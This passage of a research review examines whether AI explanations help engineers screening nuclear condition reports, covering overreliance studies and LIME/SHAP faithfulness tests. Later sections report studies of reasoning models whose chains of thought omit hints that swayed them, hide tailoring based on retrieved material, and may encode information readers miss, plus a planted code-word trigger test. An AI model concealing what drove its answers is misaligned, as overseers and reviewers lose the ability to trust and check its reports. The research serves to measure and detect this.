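This work is about locating the passage. The 2019 case study aimed to show that this was feasible and presents faster review only as a possibility, so a plant can't learn from it whether lawyers who see the passage catch more of the classifier's mistakes. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites an experiment by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the source text raised legal experts' trust and cut their editing time, but the added trust is an improvement only if the text they were editing was reliable.

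The legal shortcut also works only for relevant documents. One passage can prove that a document is relevant but not that it is irrelevant, because the relevant part might be somewhere else. Likewise, at a nuclear plant, a quotation can justify flagging a condition report, but an engineer has to read the rest of the report to confirm a dismissal.

Content moderation provides evidence on experienced reviewers. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 professional moderators at Snapchat judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts appeared alone, a third appeared with the general policy they were thought to violate, and a third had tags that marked the offending phrases and named their role, such as the group under attack or a dehumanising comparison.

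The moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average, and the tagged phrases saved them 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%. The policy text saved no time, and 80% of the moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt. Accuracy did not change significantly with either format, even on posts that came with a deliberately wrong explanation. This suggests that people who know a task well can use an explanation without being misled by it. However, the posts were short enough to read in full, and about 90% of them violated the policy. Condition reports are longer, and almost all of them are insignificant.

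### Written reasons from a language model

A language model can write a fluent reason for nearly any answer, including a wrong one. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch wrong answers when they see such reasons. They asked 162 crowdworkers to check details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers made about 30% of the details wrong. A third of the workers could open the full article, another third saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as closest to the answer, and the rest saw a reason written by a language model.

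| Shown with the answer | Seconds per answer | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| Written reason | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 40% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw written reasons caught about half as many wrong answers as the others.

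An organisation that monitored only accuracy might therefore choose the worst option. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time instead of 30%, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, accuracy would be about 95% with written reasons, 90% with the full article and 84% with the three paragraphs. Yet people given the written reasons would still accept 60% of the AI's errors.

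The study's design may have exaggerated overreliance. Irons and colleagues told the language model to justify every answer, though it sometimes gave reasons against wrong ones. Workers who saw its reasons could not open the article, and they had read that a different AI would check the answer. Reviewers at a plant might overrely less if they saw the reasons beside the full report. In the study, accuracy was similar in all three groups for simple details such as a location, but for lists and summaries it was significantly lower with written reasons than with the full article.

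*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that separately varied whether a language model's answers came with reasons and whether they came with sources. Each of 308 US adults answered eight factual questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Participants saw the model's answer to each question, and the model was wrong half the time.

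| Shown with the answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Written explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Links alone helped people whether the AI was right or wrong. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the benefit when the AI was wrong. People clicked a link in only 22% to 28% of cases, so part of the effect may have come from seeing the links rather than opening them. Some participants said that an answer without sources made them suspicious.

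Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included both the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures that put the share at about half. People could find this kind of mistake without looking anything up, and they were more accurate when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent.

Written reasons did much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used LSAT questions. Participants were right 72.5% of the time when the AI's answer came with a reason written by a language model, compared with 48.5% when they saw only the answer. They also corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5%. The published rates imply that the AI was right about 60% of the time, so people who saw the reasons outperformed it. An LSAT question contains everything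 needed to answer it, so a careful reader can test the reason against the question, but participants still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

A reason can also alert a reviewer to something they missed. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), two people screening papers for a review of time pressure in software work missed a relevant study that two language models both identified. The models' reasons led them to correct the decision. Nobody measured how often this happened compared with screening without reasons, but missing evidence is the most serious error in safety review.

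### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied the cases a classifier would pass to human reviewers. They built an AI that checks facts by searching the web, and applied it to sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which this AI was least confident, where it was only about 60% accurate. Crowdworkers checked these sentences either without help or with one of nine forms of assistance, which showed them different parts of the AI's work.

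Only one form of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy, raising it from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed people the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences the AI had misjudged, their accuracy did not fall (61.5% without the quotations and 64.0% with them).

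Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised workers' accuracy to 86% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided workers on the sentences it had misjudged. Overall, accuracy did not improve significantly.

In a later round, when the same pool of workers had become better at checking facts, quotations no longer improved their accuracy. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, reduced it below that of unaided workers. Engineers who have screened reports for years may well resemble these practised workers more than beginners, so a display that helps new staff may not help them.

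In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false, and could open two evidence documents in the same window. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, workers chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

People used 36% of the wrong verdicts when they saw no written explanation, 39% when they saw an explanation of the verdict, and 32% when they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. These differences were not significant, so written explanations do not always lead to overreliance when people have the evidence close at hand. But explanations did make people less likely to open all the evidence. Without one, 83% opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one.

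This result may be good partly because the workers were told to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable, but a plant's own records can be wrong. The evidence was also very easy to use. In an early pilot, people focused on it so much that they ignored the AI, and Warren and colleagues had to change the task.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

In the most worrying of the recent studies, showing sources did not protect specialists from false reliance on a language model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw a language model's answer with passages from medical guidelines or a textbook, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their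 own.

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. What they did when they disagreed with the model depended heavily on how they had rated the passages:

| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support the model | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
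| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

A passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support a wrong answer, even though no passage could have established one. In 15 of 23 such cases, physicians gave up a correct answer.

The last row covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, and those who already found it persuasive may have rated its passages more generously. Since every physician saw citations, the study can't show that the citations caused anyone to switch. But some specialists still found support for a wrong answer when they had the text in front of them and had to judge each passage explicitly. A plant that attaches quotations to its classifier's labels should expect some engineers to find support for wrong labels too.

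### Arguments for and against

A system can also present the case for several answers and leave the choice to the reviewer. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this on 450 people in Germany who read a mock social-media feed containing two illegal posts. Participants had to report each illegal post under the right legal provision. One group of 150 saw a single suggested provision with a short reason. Another 150 saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance, and the remaining 150 had no AI help. The AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

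When the AI was wrong, 46.0% of the people who saw a single suggestion chose the right provision, compared with 74.0% of those who saw arguments on both sides. When the AI was right, the single suggestion did slightly better, at 86.7% against 82.0%, but the difference was not significant. At face value, these percentages mean that the single suggestion would produce more right choices overall only if the AI were wrong less than about 14% of the time. The single suggestion was also quicker, with a median of about 3 minutes 24 seconds per post, compared with 3 minutes 56 seconds.

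The arguments helped most when the AI's wrong provision closely resembled the right one. People were better at rejecting irrelevant provisions even without the arguments. But the arguments did not improve the reasons people wrote in their own reports, which matters if a plant wants reviewers to document why they rejected a report.

It is unclear whether the arguments made the difference, because the group in Sekwenz and colleagues' study that saw arguments on both sides also had no recommended answer to accept. The AI's wrong provision still came with the strongest supporting arguments, while many of the alternatives had only minimal text. Bansal and colleagues had shown people evidence for both answers while still recommending one, and found no significant gain in accuracy. Jain and colleagues showed people two complete cases with opposite verdicts, which neither helped nor misled them.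 The lack of a recommendation may therefore have mattered at least as much as the arguments.

### Whether people and AI do better together

A plant that pays for both a classifier and reviewers presumably expects them to do better together than either would alone. Bansal and colleagues checked eight earlier results from experiments with explained AI and found no clear case of this. People did better with the AI than without it, but the AI alone would have done better still. The eight results include Lai and Tan's experiment and the income predictions by Zhang and colleagues described in the previous section.

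| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

According to Jain and colleagues, a 2024 review of the wider literature by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that human-AI teams frequently did worse than one of the partners would have done alone. Teams were more likely to succeed when the people were already better than the AI, or when the AI handled only part of the task. Jain and colleagues also conclude from other studies that neither numerical confidence scores nor explanations based on input features, such as highlighted words, reliably help people judge when to trust an AI, and that both can increase overreliance.

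People and AI can do better together than either does alone. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the average team did so on all three tasks, with or without explanations. Jain and colleagues had their AI decide the sentences where its confidence was high and gave the rest to groups of people, who saw its quotations and voted. This arrangement was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the people had no help. The arrangement worked because people were better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low.

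These results support sending uncertain reports to engineers, provided the engineers judge those reports better than the classifier does. But most of this research measures accuracy, which is a poor guide when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

### Why the results differ

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on Bansal's experiments, argue that one possible reason for the mixed results is that an explanation helps only if it lets a person verify the answer. The LSAT result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* fits this well, since people could test each reason against the question. The failure of highlighted words in hotel reviews fits too, because a worker can see that the classifier gave weight to the word "my" but can't check whether fake reviews use it more often. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people could compare the answer with the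 three paragraphs but had nothing to compare the written reason with.

The physicians' behavior is harder to explain, because they accepted wrong answers even though they had passages to compare them with. The account still holds if verifying an answer means establishing that the passage settles the question. A passage on the right topic may not do that, so the advice to "show the source" is then too simple. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) adds another condition, citing evidence that people can use an explanation to verify a decision only if they engage with it enough.

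Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found less overreliance when checking the AI took little effort compared with doing the task. By their explanation, people who accept an answer unchecked are often making a reasonable trade between effort and accuracy. Among the document studies, the best evidence for this explanation is how often people looked at sources. People opened links to outside websites in about a quarter of cases, but when Warren and colleagues put the evidence in the same window, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Workers in Irons and colleagues' study relied most on the AI's written reasons when the answers were lists or summaries, which take the most work to check.

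Effort alone doesn't explain how often people catch wrong answers. Irons and colleagues' workers caught most of them when they had the full article, the slowest format to use. That may be partly because the researchers excluded anyone who repeatedly failed to open the article, which a plant can't do with its hurried engineers. Written reasons also make an answer easier to accept, so a shorter, clearer explanation will not necessarily lead to more checking. Warren and colleagues' participants opened less evidence when they had an explanation to read.

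Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reduced overreliance by making people think before they relied on the AI, for example by having them decide first, but people disliked it. The physicians also answered first, and they still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. No group of physicians saw the model's answer from the start, so deciding first may still have prevented some mistakes. In the screening of papers, people had also decided first, and they noticed something they had missed when they read the models' reasons. Sekwenz and colleagues' arguments for and against are another way to make people think, and reviewers took about half a minute longer per post with them.

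A plant could reasonably accept an extra half minute per report for the few reports near its threshold. It would be harder to justify for 20,000 reports a year, where it adds up to about 167 hours. Reviewers who dislike a procedure may find ways around it, so the plant would need to check that they still follow it after the first few months.

### One condition report shown in three ways

The following report, rule and score are constructed for illustration. An operator writes:

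"Found about a cup of oil on the floor under standby feedwater pump B. Wiped it up. Oil in the sight glass was below the lower mark. Topped up to normal. Pump stayed available throughout. Suggest another look next week."

The sight glass is a small window that shows the oil level. Under the plant's invented rule, a standby safety pump with oil below the lower mark counts as out of service until an engineer has assessed it. The classifier labels the report "significant" with a score of 0.62, and the plant could display this in any of three ways:

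| Display | What the engineer can check quickly | What the engineer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Label and 0.62 | Nothing about this report | What is wrong, and which rule might apply |
| The same, with "oil", "floor" and "pump" highlighted | Whether the words appear, and what surrounds them | Why they matter |
| The same, with the sentence about the sight glass and the rule | Whether the sentence is in the report, whether the rule is current and covers pump B, and whether the sentence meets it | Whether the rest of the report changes the conclusion |

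Given only the score, the engineer has to read the whole report and remember the rule. Even an audited score would only help the engineer decide how carefully to read, not what to look for.

The highlights draw the engineer's attention to the spill, which the operator has already cleaned up. A report about an oil can knocked over beside the pump could have the same three words highlighted. The engineer might decide that the classifier had given too much weight to a puddle and reject the report.

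The quoted sentence and the rule give the engineer a specific claim to test, which might take less than a minute. But the quotation could still mislead if, according to another part of the report, a crew had already taken pump B out of service and drained its oil for maintenance. The sentence about the sight glass would still be accurate, but the low oil level would no longer be a sign of trouble. An engineer who read only the quotation would make the physicians' mistake of accepting a relevant passage as proof.

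Suppose the classifier had labelled the report "not significant" and quoted "Pump stayed available throughout". The engineer could confirm in seconds that the operator wrote this, but it is only the operator's opinion, and it is wrong under the rule. The sentence that shows this is two lines earlier, and the engineer would find it only by reading the report. A plant could therefore let engineers confirm a flag from the quotation and the rule, but require them to read the full report before they reject one.

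## Whether an explanation shows what the classifier did

In the leaking pump example, an engineer could check the quoted sentence about the sight glass against the report and the rule. But the classifier might have given the report its 0.62 for some other reason, such as the word "standby" or the operator's name. A quotation can therefore be verifiable (a reviewer can use it to check the output faster than by redoing the review) without being faithful (reporting what produced the output).

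An explanation can also be faithful but of little use to a reviewer. The software might correctly report that a score was high because a particular inspector wrote the report, but the engineer would learn nothing about the pump. An engineer deciding on one report mainly needs a verifiable explanation, while people who repair the classifier or investigate why it dismissed a report need a faithful one.

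In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) repeat a warning from earlier research that an explanation can look reasonable to a reader and still misrepresent how the model reached its output.

### Weights in a readable model

The explanation of a readable model's score is the calculation that produced it. Taking logarithms turns the word-frequency formula described earlier from a product into a sum, so each phrase adds a fixed amount. Starting odds of 2 to 998 become −6.2, and a phrase that multiplies the odds by ten adds 2.3. Three such phrases bring the total to 0.7, which corresponds to the 67% calculated earlier. If the report contains only those phrases, the starting value and the three additions account for the whole score.

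Real reports contain many more phrases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that people can't reasonably understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it. In the earlier example of a 200-word report with 597 overlapping phrases, a display of ten phrases would show the engineer correct numbers but leave out nearly all of the phrases' combined effect on the odds.

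The weights also explain only their own part of the system. At Exelon, a neural network combined the text score with the yes/no answers, so a list of phrases would not show why the final confidence was high.

### Word importance computed afterwards

When a model has no readable weights, a second program can estimate how much each word matters by changing the text and recording how the score responds. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). Suppose a classifier gives the invented report "Standby pump leaking oil" a score of 0.80. LIME would explain the score as follows:

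1. It makes many copies of the report, each with some words removed at random.
2. It has the classifier score every copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a simple formula to the scores, with a starting value and a fixed amount for each word present.
5. It highlights the words with the largest amounts.

Five versions of the report might score as follows:

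| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Standby pump leaking oil | 0.80 |
| Standby pump oil | 0.35 |
| Pump leaking oil | 0.70 |
| Standby leaking | 0.60 |
| Pump | 0.10 |

One formula fits all five: start at 0.05, then add 0.45 for "leaking", 0.15 for "oil", 0.10 for "standby" and 0.05 for "pump". LIME would therefore highlight "leaking" most strongly. With a real classifier no such formula fits exactly, so LIME looks for the one that minimises

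sum over copies of closeness to the original × (classifier's score − formula's score)²

LIME needs only a model's scores, so a plant can use it on a vendor's closed model, but each explanation requires many scores. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested a new, fast type of classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. Explaining one output from 512 altered copies of the input took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds. With a language model that wrote out its answers, it would take 4 to 41 minutes. At 41 minutes each, explaining 400 flagged reports one after another would take more than 11 days.

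LIME can uncover serious faults that an accuracy test misses. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on arbitrary words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism. In the example reproduced in *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), removing that one word lowers the classifier's predicted probability of atheism from 0.58 to 0.43.

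Measures of word importance are less reliable when several words have the same effect. For example, a classifier might give 0.90 to any report that contains "leaking" or "dripping" and 0.10 to all others. If a report contains both words, removing either one doesn't change the score, so a program that removes one word at a time would rate both as unimportant. LIME removes several words at once, but it gives most weight to copies close to the original, and most of those still contain at least one of the two words.

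SHAP, another widely used method, handles this case better. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, which *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes as an average of the effect of adding each feature to every possible subset of the others. For a word in a report, this comes to

importance = average, over all orders of adding the words, of (score just after adding the word − score just before)

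The first of "leaking" and "dripping" to be added raises the score by 0.80, and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a weight of 0.40. But if the classifier gave 0.90 only to reports with both words, the second word added would raise the score by 0.80, and each would again get 0.40. So an engineer who discovers that "leaking" referred to a different pump can't tell from the weights whether "dripping" alone would have triggered the flag.

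### Quoted passages

Software can produce a quotation in at least two ways. The legal review tools described in the previous section display the snippet that the classifier scores highest. This shows that the classifier responds to that snippet, but the document's score may depend on a combination of passages. A developer can also ask a language model for a label and a supporting quotation. The quotation may then fit the label even though the model based the label on something else.

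A program can check that a quotation is genuine regardless of what produced the label. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a software vendor, describes such checks for values that a model extracts from documents. The program looks for an exact match, then for a close match in case the formatting differs. It also searches near expected field labels such as "Amount Due:". A number that appears in the document but in the wrong role gets a lower confidence score. None of these steps uses a language model, so they can catch an invented value even when the model reports it with high confidence.

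They can't show that a genuine sentence settles the question, which was the difficulty for the physicians in the previous section.

### Written reasons

A language model generates a reason one token at a time, like the rest of its output. If the label comes first, the written reason can't have produced it. If the reason comes first, it may or may not influence the label.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways a chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model generates before its answer, can be unfaithful. No single test detects all three. The text may justify an answer the model had in effect already reached. The model may need the extra computation that comes with generating text, although the words don't describe that computation. Or the wording may carry information that a human reader would not notice.

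### Removing the highlighted words

If the highlighted words really produced a score, removing them should lower it, and keeping only them should roughly preserve it. El Kacemi and colleagues used both tests, which other researchers often write as

comprehensiveness = score of the full text − score without the highlighted words

sufficiency = score of the full text − score of the highlighted words alone

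A faithful explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Delaunay applied these tests to the smallest of the new classifiers, using artificial emergency-room notes and asking whether the patient needed immediate care. Removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the score by 0.455 on average, compared with 0.052 for random words, so LIME had found words that mattered to the classifier. However, the classifier answered this question correctly for only 63% of the notes, so faithful highlights are not evidence that the output is right.

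Explanations also did better than chance in similar tests on other data. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), which used tables of shipment data, removing the five features that SHAP ranked highest moved the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for random features. In *TT-XAI* (2025), which tested LIME on 20 clinical cases, the average score during removal was 0.668 when LIME considered only keywords and clinical terms, compared with 0.742 when it considered every word. A lower average is better because the score should fall quickly once the important words are gone.

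These tests are somewhat circular, since LIME and SHAP themselves find important words by removing words. A text with words missing is also unlike the texts the classifier normally receives, so the score may change simply because the text is odd.

Delaunay avoided the circularity by planting words whose effect was known. The instructions told the classifier to mark a routine note as urgent if it contained a code word such as "velvet". In some versions, any one of two or three code words was enough. Delaunay then counted how many of the code words each method placed at the top of its ranking, using only cases in which the classifier had followed the rule:

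| Rule | Removing one word at a time | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three | 64% | 57% | 100% |

With three interchangeable words, a random ranking found 41%, so LIME was not much better than chance. Each row covers fewer than 30 cases, and the notes were short, so SHAP's perfect record might not hold for long reports. But condition reports often repeat the same point, and an operator may write that a pump "failed", "tripped" and "would not restart".

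A change in training can make explanations worse without affecting accuracy. El Kacemi and colleagues trained LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, to identify alleged violations in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They added a training penalty intended to reduce bias. Classification performance stayed the same, but in all five training runs the words SHAP ranked highest became worse at reproducing the model's output. A scrambled version of the penalty had the same effect. A plant that has tested its explanations should therefore test them again after retraining, even if the miss rate hasn't changed.

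### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier, depend on what the classifier has learned. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the highlights before and after. If the highlights depend on what the classifier has learned, they should change greatly.

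Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same highlights for the ruined classifiers as for the intact ones. Their highlights resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Some others gave mixed results, because their highlights still looked convincing even though a numerical comparison showed that the pattern of positive and negative importance had broken down.

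Adebayo and colleagues also trained classifiers on randomly shuffled labels, so they could only memorise their training examples. Some methods still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the image. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomisation and found that it did change the output of image methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP.

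The results for particular image methods don't transfer directly to LIME, which calculates its weights from the classifier's own scores. But it is still dangerous to judge LIME's explanations by how they look. A program could highlight every equipment name and every word for damage without using the classifier, and its highlights would look sensible on most condition reports.

### Planting a cue

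Written reasons need a different test because they have no numerical weights. A tester asks a model a question with and without a cue, such as a hint that someone favours answer B. If the answer changes to B, the cue almost certainly influenced it, and a faithful reason should mention the cue. The result is

acknowledgement rate = reasons that mention the cue ÷ answers that the cue changed

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this test to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that biases such as suggested answers swayed language models whose explanations never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

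Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method and model family predicted it better than size did. If a plant's classifier changed 20 labels because of an irrelevant remark in the reports, the worst of these models would mention the remark in about 8 cases and the best in about 18. Small differences between models mean little, because Young had earlier found that three ways of judging the same reasons gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

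Reviewers may see even less than these rates suggest. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that words related to the hint appeared in 87.5% of the hidden chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. These figures count mentions of the hint, which is not quite the same as acknowledging its influence. A plant that displays only a short reason from the final answer may be leaving out the most informative part.

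In document review, the cue would usually be in the document itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models evidence of a person's preferences, for instance on politics, either in the user's message or in material that a tool had retrieved. All 15 disclosed less often that they had tailored their answer when the evidence was in the retrieved material, with rates 8 to 77 percentage points lower. Disclosure was also less common when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when it received a summary.

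Telling the models to name every source and its influence did not reliably solve the problem. The gap in undisclosed tailoring narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because undisclosed tailoring became more common when the evidence was in the user's message. The questions were matters of opinion, so the rates may differ for condition reports. Even so, a plant should put test cues in the reports as well as in the prompt.

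An incomplete chain of thought could still help a monitor notice that something is wrong, but in the same study it helped only slightly. Gema and colleagues had a second model judge whether an answer was tailored. The second model did moderately well with only the conversation and the answer. Adding the chain of thought improved its AUROC by at most 0.02, with no clear improvement for retrieved material.

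The newest commercial models show no single trend in faithfulness. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its internal tests, though less in more powerful models. OpenAI's documentation suggests that GPT-6 Astra is less faithful than a previous-generation model in some situations. None of the three leading developers publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, so a plant can't yet choose a model for its faithfulness without testing it.

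### Validation or explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. They would rely on thorough validation instead. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* draws on their argument to warn clinicians that an explanation added afterwards can't give the reasons for a prediction about an individual patient.

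The planted-word results support them on this point. SHAP and LIME may be faithful on average, but an engineer can't tell from one set of highlights whether the method failed in that case. An average acknowledgement rate has the same weakness, because a reader can't tell from a written reason whether it omits a cue.

Defenders of explanations reply that a simplified explanation can still be useful. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, records the argument that the ideal gas law is also a simplification but still helps people understand gases. The comparison is only partly fair, because physicists know that the law becomes inaccurate at high pressure, and they can measure the pressure. Engineers seldom have an equivalent way to tell when a particular set of highlights is misleading.

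Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept that critics have valid concerns but defend explanation as useful in medicine. The "Posting" example partly supports them, because an explanation exposed a fault in a classifier that had passed an accuracy test. Validation on messages from elsewhere would probably have exposed the fault too. But a nuclear plant may not have enough significant reports for a second validation, so explanations are worth using to look for faults in a model, even if they can't justify its individual decisions.

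Scholars disagree on whether explanations should be required. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review, found that explainability was considered unnecessary for ethical use in 27 publications, sometimes depending on the context, and necessary in 17.

### Explanations and the dismissed pile

Another advantage of validation for safety screening is that it can cover dismissed reports, while explanations reach reviewers only with flagged ones. In the invented audit, perfect explanations might help engineers recognise all 32 significant reports that were flagged, but the plant would still miss the estimated eight that were dismissed.

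Generating explanations for dismissed reports would not solve this, even if someone had time to read them. As in legal review, a quotation can support a flag, whether or not it affected the score, but it can't confirm a dismissal. Word importance doesn't help much either. A low weight on a crucial word may accurately show that the classifier made little use of it, but only someone who already knew the word was crucial would see a problem.

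Sometimes the classifier never receives the crucial words. The version of LegalBERT that El Kacemi and colleagues used reads only the first and last 256 tokens of a document, and about 80% of the judgments were too long for it to read in full. Any word in the omitted middle would have an importance of zero, the same as a word that the model read but did not use.

Faithful explanations can help with dismissed reports after someone has found a miss by other means, such as a random check. An engineer could alter the missed report and rescore it. If editing the middle of the text never changes the score, the classifier is probably not processing that part, and the plant can have people review all other reports of that length.

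### What readable models cost in accuracy

A readable model has an advantage here because engineers can look for missing phrases before it dismisses anything, but it may be less accurate. In an article quoted by the trade publication HealthExec, Babic and colleagues accept lower accuracy in some settings for the sake of procedural fairness, although they consider the general enthusiasm for explainability overstated.

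It is unclear how much accuracy would be lost by using a readable model instead of a language model on condition reports. None of the nuclear results described earlier compares the two on the same reports, as Rudin's weaker rule would require. Evidence from other kinds of text suggests that the loss depends on the task. Simple models can do well when the vocabulary is a strong clue to the answer. For example, the word-weight classifier in Lai and Tan's experiment far outperformed people at spotting fake hotel reviews.

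Ignoring how words combine can greatly reduce accuracy when the meaning depends on it. Delaunay used 300 sentence pairs from HANS, in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but follows from it only half the time. A model that judged by shared words alone would always answer "follows" and be right 50% of the time. The four larger classifiers were right 89% to 94% of the time, and the smallest 66%. HANS was designed to expose this weakness, so the gap should be much smaller on ordinary reports. Still, "pump tripped after valve closed" and "valve closed after pump tripped" contain the same words and may call for different responses.

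The readable model could work better for long reports, since it counts phrases and has no length limit. A plant could also combine the two approaches by having a language model answer fixed questions, such as whether the oil was below the mark, and support each "yes" with a quotation. A short table of points would then turn the answers into a score. Engineers could read the table and check the quotations, but a wrong "no" would be as hard to notice as any other dismissal.

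The plant could also use both models. The language model would screen every report, a readable model would check the ones it doesn't flag, and a person would review any report that either model flags. The readable model's lower accuracy would then add to reviewers' work instead of causing extra misses. If it flagged 400 more reports a year, reviewing them would cost the plant about $45,000 at EPRI's figure of $112 per report.
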